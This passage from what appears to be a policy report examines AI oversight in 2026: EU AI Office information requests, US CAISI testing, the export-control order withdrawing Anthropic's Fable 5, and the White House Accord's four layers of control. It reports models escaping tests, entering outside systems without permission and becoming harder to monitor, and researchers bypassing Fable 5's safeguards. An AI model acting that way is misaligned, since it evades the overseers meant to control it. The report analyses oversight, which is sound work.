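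The Commission has also interpreted the Code more openly. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Code's rules on who inside a company must manage severe risks. The study analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. Because the interpretation is public, critics can identify exactly where they think it is too lenient. The exception for marginal risk deserves a similar public study, because companies will be tempted to use it just when competition is fiercest.

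### The first formal requests

Accounts differ on when the AI Office first used its new powers. Mätzler gives 24 August 2026, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the information requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

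The office sent questions about safety to selected developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

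The AI Office sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. These companies had not published detailed summaries of their training content and, according to Mondaq, had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Some may not have been in breach, since older models have until 2027 to comply. But the office knew less about these companies than about those that had taken part, and a formal request was the obvious way to find out more. By questioning them, the office also rewarded the companies that had been willing to talk.

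The drawback of that reward is that the Act's fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so a company that keeps up a friendly dialogue may avoid the questions on which a false answer carries the greatest penalty. The office would do better to put the important questions formally to every developer, including those it knows best.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The commentary on Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding. For certain AI systems that the office supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. A provider of a general-purpose model that wanted to delay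 might still try to argue from the title that answering was optional.

### Questions about the incidents

The Commission at first refused to say who had received the requests. In October it named OpenAI and Anthropic, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. A request for information comes before any formal proceedings, though some outlets called the requests an investigation.

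On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents have been doing.

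The Commission had been in close contact with both companies since July, so its admission suggests that dialogue has limits. Early warnings from a company are useful, but an overseer cannot learn from them what the company left out or never noticed.

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models during testing. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies. Even if the interpretation prevails, the office could respond to a test that has gone wrong but would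 have little say over whether the test was safe to run. AISI, which has no legal powers, may see more of a model at that stage.

By late November 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or formal findings against any provider of a general-purpose model. It was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible, but requests for information always come first.

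### Outside checks on the office

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had recently held its first meeting when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) in August. Besides answering questions, the panel can send the office a formal alert under Article 90 of the Act if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can ignore an alert, but it would then have to explain why to experts who know the subject as well as its own staff do. In October Virkkunen convened the panel to discuss the summer's incidents.

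The Act also creates an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups. At its second meeting, in November 2026, the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, and the AI Office reported on its enforcement work. This gives public-interest groups a more equal position than they had in drafting the Code, but it is still far short of tripartism, because the forum can only give advice. It has no right to see a company's replies or to take the company to court if the office does nothing.

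People who work with providers can also report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool. A similar tool could have helped the Boeing engineers whose doubts about MCAS never reached the FAA. Article 89 gives businesses that build products on someone else's model the right to complain about its provider. The general complaint tool covers AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot, but not the models underneath, so a campaign group that suspects a developer of poor safety testing has no equivalent right to complain about the model. The office treats everything it receives through these tools as confidential, so outsiders will have trouble judging whether it follows up.

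Public money pays for the office, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies, but the Commission, its parent institution, wants European industry to adopt more AI. The office's new lead scientific adviser works on adoption as well as on testing models. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI. Campaigners accuse him of serious conflicts of interest, including large shareholdings in AI companies, and the Ombudsman has opened an inquiry, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. His post is separate from the AI Office, and there is no sign that he has influenced its enforcement. But the office's leaders, like AISI's, still answer to an institution with a stake in the industry's success.

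### Whether cooperation delayed enforcement

The Act ruled out fines before August 2026 whatever the AI Office did, so the dialogues did not delay the first fine. This wait proved badly timed. In the last months before the office's enforcement powers began, models became capable of serious cyberattacks, and the office had to ask for access to them.

The office seems to have used the time well. It sent its first requests within about three weeks and already knew which companies had not published training summaries. Its safety questions covered monitoring after release, which it had discussed with signatories in July. If it had first met the companies in August, it would probably have needed longer to decide what to ask.

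The effect on compliance is less encouraging. More than 30 companies had still not published a training summary a year after the duty began, and patience with signatories could not influence companies that had not signed. Among those that did cooperate, the two with the most publicised incidents had not given the Commission a full account four months later. It is too early to call this capture, or even leniency, since a careful regulator needs time to establish the facts before punishing. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also kept collecting findings while the bank grew weaker, which is a reason not to wait too long.

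According to Uuk, three research and advocacy organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to follow the requests with the rest of the Act's powers. They also objected that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop ways to verify those declarations. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a sensible next step, because it would let the office check the companies' answers itself and requires no finding that a company has broken the law.

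## US testing agreements and the order that withdrew Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw two models worldwide, three days after their release. The department relied on export-control law and published no reasons. Until then, federal oversight of frontier developers had rested on voluntary agreements, and it is still officially voluntary. The European Commission gained the power to take an AI model off the market two months later, on a date that companies had long known.

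### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

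On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. CAISI can test their models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This formal access is close to that of Britain's AISI, but the developer decides what to supply, and CAISI cannot penalise one that withholds a model.

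By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had never released, according to NIST's announcement as relayed by Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The figure suggests that developers cooperate, but it doesn't show which models CAISI tested, what it found or whether any developer changed a model as a result. CAISI has published some results, including those of its joint tests with AISI in 2024. Outsiders have nothing to compare with its conclusions about models that never reached the public.

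### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became director of CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to anonymous sources in the *Washington Post*, which Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes. The Commerce Department's milder account, reported in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), is that it decided to move in a different direction and chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired.

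Nearly everyone who knows how companies train and test frontier models has worked for one of a handful of developers, and Burns had recently worked for two of them. Removing him avoided the risk that he would favour a former employer, but CAISI lost his experience. MeriTalk noted that Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He knew how to manage government science, but his published career history includes no work at a frontier developer.

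The conflict of interest was real, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models. The subject was also in the news. A few days earlier, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) had described how an adviser to President Biden hired staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. But a neutral rule would have treated Burns's earlier job at OpenAI the same way. The reported objection was only to Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

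Officials could have taken a narrower precaution by having Burns sell any shares he held in Anthropic and leave decisions about the company to a deputy. This would have kept him out of some of CAISI's most important work, but the other four companies would still have faced a director who knew their industry from the inside.

Fall also left quickly, resigning on 20 July, three months after taking over, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting head as well, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Companies that deal with a testing body for years can gain an advantage over it simply because their staff remember more of what the two sides agreed.

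### What the order of June 2026 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the event.

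Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how capable AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer can:

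- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises the government to create a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval for developing or releasing AI models.

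The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public launch. Officials get an early look, but the order gives them no way to delay a launch if they find something alarming on the last day. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

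The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows a lot about real attackers, so it is a sensible judge of how dangerous a hacking tool is, but it has less practice than a civilian regulator in explaining its decisions to the public. The other officials must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other bodies. CAISI's testers, who have worked with the developers the longest, therefore make no decisions of their own under the order.

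Letting companies help choose the trusted partners is practical because they know which customers can use a model safely. But early access to a powerful model is worth money, so a developer will be inclined to offer it to valuable customers, and an administration may prefer companies it likes. The order states the purpose of early access but sets no criteria for who should get it.

Industry had some influence on the time limit. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. The companies sought a change and got much of it, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Meeting the rest would take a standard for how much time the public interest required, which is missing. Ninety days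 may have been longer than necessary, and nobody has published an estimate of how long it takes to test a model thoroughly.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented the framework to companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August, and those that attended agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

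The government planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Observers had expected to see the framework because the order classifies the testing process but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported an official's reply that the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

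There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The case is weaker for keeping the public from knowing how long a review takes, which officials take part, or what happens if a company and the government disagree.

Secrecy also favours the companies already involved. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that leading companies had yet to see the details on the morning of the meeting. Semafor added that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stigler's idea that large firms benefit from rules their rivals cannot easily meet applies even though joining is voluntary, because a small developer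 that cannot read the rules will find it difficult to show customers that it follows them.

### From release to withdrawal

The Fable 5 episode took place after the order was signed but before the framework was complete. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

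Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations worked with Anthropic's staff for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company also says the government explicitly approved the release.

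The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. According to the White House, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing to be threatened.

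On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow weakness and the government overreacted. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem.

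At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere (Bloomberg, 2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that he also threatened criminal charges.

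Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

That evening Anthropic published its objections. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It had reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also discover. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

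The government had a better argument than the one it made in public, which was that a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could matter because of what a later attacker might obtain through it, even if the researchers who first found it obtained nothing new. Only those safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic answered that a narrow bypass does not unlock the rest of the model, and that it had seen no bypass with a harmful result. Whether the weakness was narrow is a technical question that both sides' testers could have examined before the models were withdrawn.

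### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic engineers met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. The talks ended that day without an agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. The public could read the order only because Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June.

Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. A company would need most of this information to comply with such an order or to contest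 it.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps:

| Date of letter | What changed | What the department reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Any foreign person needed a licence to use either model | Controls applied "until further notice" |
| 26 June | Listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence | The right to change the list at any time |
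| 30 June | Nobody needed a licence for either model | The right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick, in his second letter, credited Anthropic with addressing the risks but did not make clear how it had done so. According to the third letter, Anthropic committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

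Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter the company had trained, which blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic had also repeated the researchers' work on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. This is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little help, but Anthropic chose and ran the comparison itself.

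CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government acted against the model. The finding should have appeared in a CAISI document that explained the reasons for it, not as a sentence in the tested company's announcement.

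Anthropic also promised to cooperate more than before. It would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, assign staff to work beside government evaluators, and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. These promises should help officials learn more about the models and safeguards, but they also make the government's testers more dependent on a company they test. If CAISI comes to rely on Anthropic's computers and engineers, its staff will have a practical reason to keep the company content, even if Lutnick makes threats against it.

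### Doubts about the legal basis

As Mehta noted, neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a mandate to act on AI incidents. In June the department in effect used export law for that purpose, through an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and that they often precede public rules. No earlier letter had covered access to an AI model by foreigners worldwide.

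Lutnick relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another concerning exports that may reach military intelligence services in particular countries. A risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian shop assistant. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

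A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds unpersuasive the argument that access should count as an export because foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities by questioning it on a large scale. BIS does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

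Congress seems to have had similar doubts. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, particularly for the weights themselves.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, giving the courts an opportunity to examine the order's legal basis. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a company in Anthropic's position. Even if the legal basis is weak, few executives would risk criminal charges to test it while their newest product is unavailable. A backstop of doubtful legality can therefore be effective until a judge strikes it down, after which developers would know that the government had nothing in its place.

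### One large power with no steps before it

Ayres and Braithwaite expected an agency with only one severe penalty, like the television regulator in their example, hardly ever to use it, but the Commerce Department used one three days after a release. Officials who thought that Anthropic was not taking them seriously went from telephone calls to a worldwide licence requirement, apparently because they had no warning notice or fine to use first.

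People familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios much the same, saying that officials used a blunt instrument in haste because they could not keep up with the technology. The later letters also show that smaller steps were available, since Lutnick restored one model to some users before he restored both to everyone. He could have begun by restricting only the functions in question, or by giving Anthropic a week to produce a better filter. The EU's AI Act and American banking law both provide for such steps.

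BIS's letters are also private, unlike most formal orders against banks. Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The order of 2 June does not provide these procedures, and the companies' White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too.

Unpredictable penalties can weaken deterrence even when they are severe. Suppose that a developer saves c by cutting a safeguard, and that a penalty costs it L. Let d be the chance of the penalty if it cuts the safeguard and q the chance if it keeps it. A firm that cares only about money will keep the safeguard if

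(d − q) × L ≥ c

In the earlier invented example of a partly captured overseer with a fine in reserve, c is 100, L is 830 and d is 0.25. If the government never punishes a careful firm, q is 0 and the firm keeps the safeguard, because the expected penalty for cutting it is 207.5 and the safeguard costs only 100. Once q rises above about 0.13, the firm does better to cut the safeguard. If careful and careless firms face the same risk of punishment, no penalty, however large, gives the firm a reason to keep it. The calculation assumes that an undeserved penalty costs the firm as much as a deserved one, which seems reasonable when the penalty is a model's withdrawal from sale.

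### A credible backstop or a political weapon

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the action as a lesson for other developers. Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order. A regulatory backstop is supposed to work this way, with the threat of enforcement encouraging companies to cooperate.

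Some later events support him. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic made commitments to have the controls lifted, and developers accepted the framework in August. However, most of them had signed testing agreements with CAISI before anyone used export controls against a model, so the threat cannot explain all of their cooperation.

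OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any authority for mandatory approval. A company reading the order and Lutnick's statement could reasonably conclude that the government will still require approval when it wants to.

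The other reading is that officials used the power against a company they disliked. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that organisations doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, that restriction exceeded his department's authority. No other AI company had faced an equivalent measure, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. When the export controls arrived in June, Hegseth celebrated them as vindication.

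Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Officials also talked about Anthropic in personal terms. One told Axios "they screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter if the company could not make its safeguards unbreakable. A better attitude from the company should not satisfy an overseer concerned with the model's safety.

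Several facts count against a purely political explanation. Amazon raised the alarm, not a political opponent. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and the White House had been trying to repair relations with Anthropic. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had produced a technical fix. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought the controls might reflect a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response, and rejected the idea that Washington had aimed them at Europe.

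Others were less forgiving. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The R Street Institute, which generally opposes AI regulation, asked whether officials could now switch off an American model whenever someone reported a vulnerability. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of oversight made a similar complaint, writing that the administration had bypassed its own order and used the "least answerable instrument it had".

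The published evidence is not enough to show which reading is right. That would require the department's assessment of Fable 5 and the results of the same tests on rival models. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he named CAISI as the body that assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because such letters do not require it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy in private letters to single companies.

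Kessler's answer also affects CAISI, which belongs to the department that sent the letter and lacks the separation between testers and regulator that British MPs have proposed. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model may now wonder whether telling CAISI will bring help or a licence requirement. Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks quickly will be most useful if the company can expect a measured response to its reports.

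Some emergencies would justify acting before explaining, such as a public model helping attackers shut down hospitals. But an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless officials gave the company written reasons, heard its reply and published as much as security allowed. An independent official or a judge could read the classified part. Under such a rule, the order would still have withdrawn Anthropic's models on 12 June, but the department would have had to give its reasons by 26 June or let the order expire. Instead, it sent a second private letter that day.

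## The White House Accord of September 2026

Three months after lifting the export controls on Fable 5, the Trump administration asked the leading developers to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord takes the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence".

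Trump called the accord "morally binding". In practice this means political and reputational pressure, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains, because the document gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. Its effectiveness depends on how precisely the companies have stated their commitments and on the consequences they would face for breaking them.

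### Four layers of control

The accord is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The accord describes four layers of "controls and audits". In the table below, "alignment" means the extent to which a model acts as its developer intends.

| Layer | Its task | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems | How strict the controls must be, and what result should stop a release |
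| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a model |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, which methods to use, and who may read the report |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and ensure that problems are fixed | What the directors must do about a serious problem |

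The wording on other systems responds to recent events. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

National Law Review calls the outside auditor the most interesting part of the accord, because managers would no longer be the only people judging whether their own controls work. But the auditor checks only whether a control does what the company designed it to do, so a company could pass with a weak one, such as reviewing one in a thousand of its agents' actions. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and the FAA has rules that an aircraft must meet. The accord sets no such standard, and no official has to approve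 the ones that companies set for themselves. It therefore stays at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries, where the industry regulates itself.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies also choose their own auditors, since the accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed one. The internal team is in much the same position as Boeing's authorised representatives, except that no regulator like the FAA receives its findings.

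The board committee may be the most useful layer, because directors can overrule managers. National Law Review observes that a company may have an enormous financial incentive to release a model even when testing has found unresolved risks. Under the accord, directors would hear about those risks from someone other than the managers who want the release. Their freedom to act on that information would vary. At Meta, for example, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The accord also does not define an "independent" committee.

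No government agency supervises any of this, and the companies do not have to publish the auditors' reports. If a company says it has passed an audit, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the audit was thorough or lenient.

### "Should", "will" and "committed"

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines the accord's wording from the viewpoint of a former negotiator of binding agreements who worked on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee can require companies to reduce the national security risks of a foreign investment, and by law the resulting agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

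In the accord's central sentence, the companies write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The author objects that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The companies use the firmer "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

This is a fair criticism of the central sentence, but the signatories do make a clumsily worded promise near the end, where they describe the controls and audits as critical and write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The more serious problem is that the promise is hard to check. Even if "should" were changed to "shall", the duty would still be to have "robust" controls, and a company accused of breaking it could reply that its controls were robust. A promise to hire an auditor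 by a certain day would be much easier to check.

### Dates for the first steps

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. That day, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The following Sunday he instead announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff.

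The Force's main task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and public-interest groups. Public-interest groups therefore have a contact in government, but Trump's announcement did not give them the right, which tripartism would require, to see what the companies tell the government.

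On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. Quoting a White House statement, CNA (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to several dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. The companies would also announce how they planned to introduce controls that monitor their models' alignment and stop them entering other systems in unexpected ways.
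- By 31 January 2027, the companies would have minimum internal standards for their controls. Each would also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

These dates are the most useful addition to the accord so far, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a question with a definite answer. But the White House statement promises a public announcement only about the controls, so a company could hire an auditor without naming it. The word "aim" also lets a company miss the date for its board committee without breaking its commitment.

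The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to help a company write better standards, but it would then be auditing against standards it had helped write. The statement also leaves unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. A common set would let outsiders compare the companies if the companies published it.

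According to AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage*, every signatory already had all four layers when it signed. If so, the companies gave up very little. But the December agreement set deadlines for forming a team and hiring an auditor, which suggests that at least some of them still had work to do. Alternatively, they may have accepted the deadlines because they could meet them by renaming existing arrangements.

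### The commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Others, including Nvidia, joined later, bringing the total to sixteen. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments.

In 2023 the companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models could do, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) applies the promises about particular models only to generative models more powerful overall than the company's best existing one. The companies intended the commitments to last until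 regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations had appeared by September 2026, so the commitments still applied by their own terms.

The accord is less detailed than its predecessor, as Homeland Security News Wire notes. It does add a standing internal team, an auditor of the controls and a role for directors, but it drops public reporting, the part of the earlier commitments that let outsiders check the rest.

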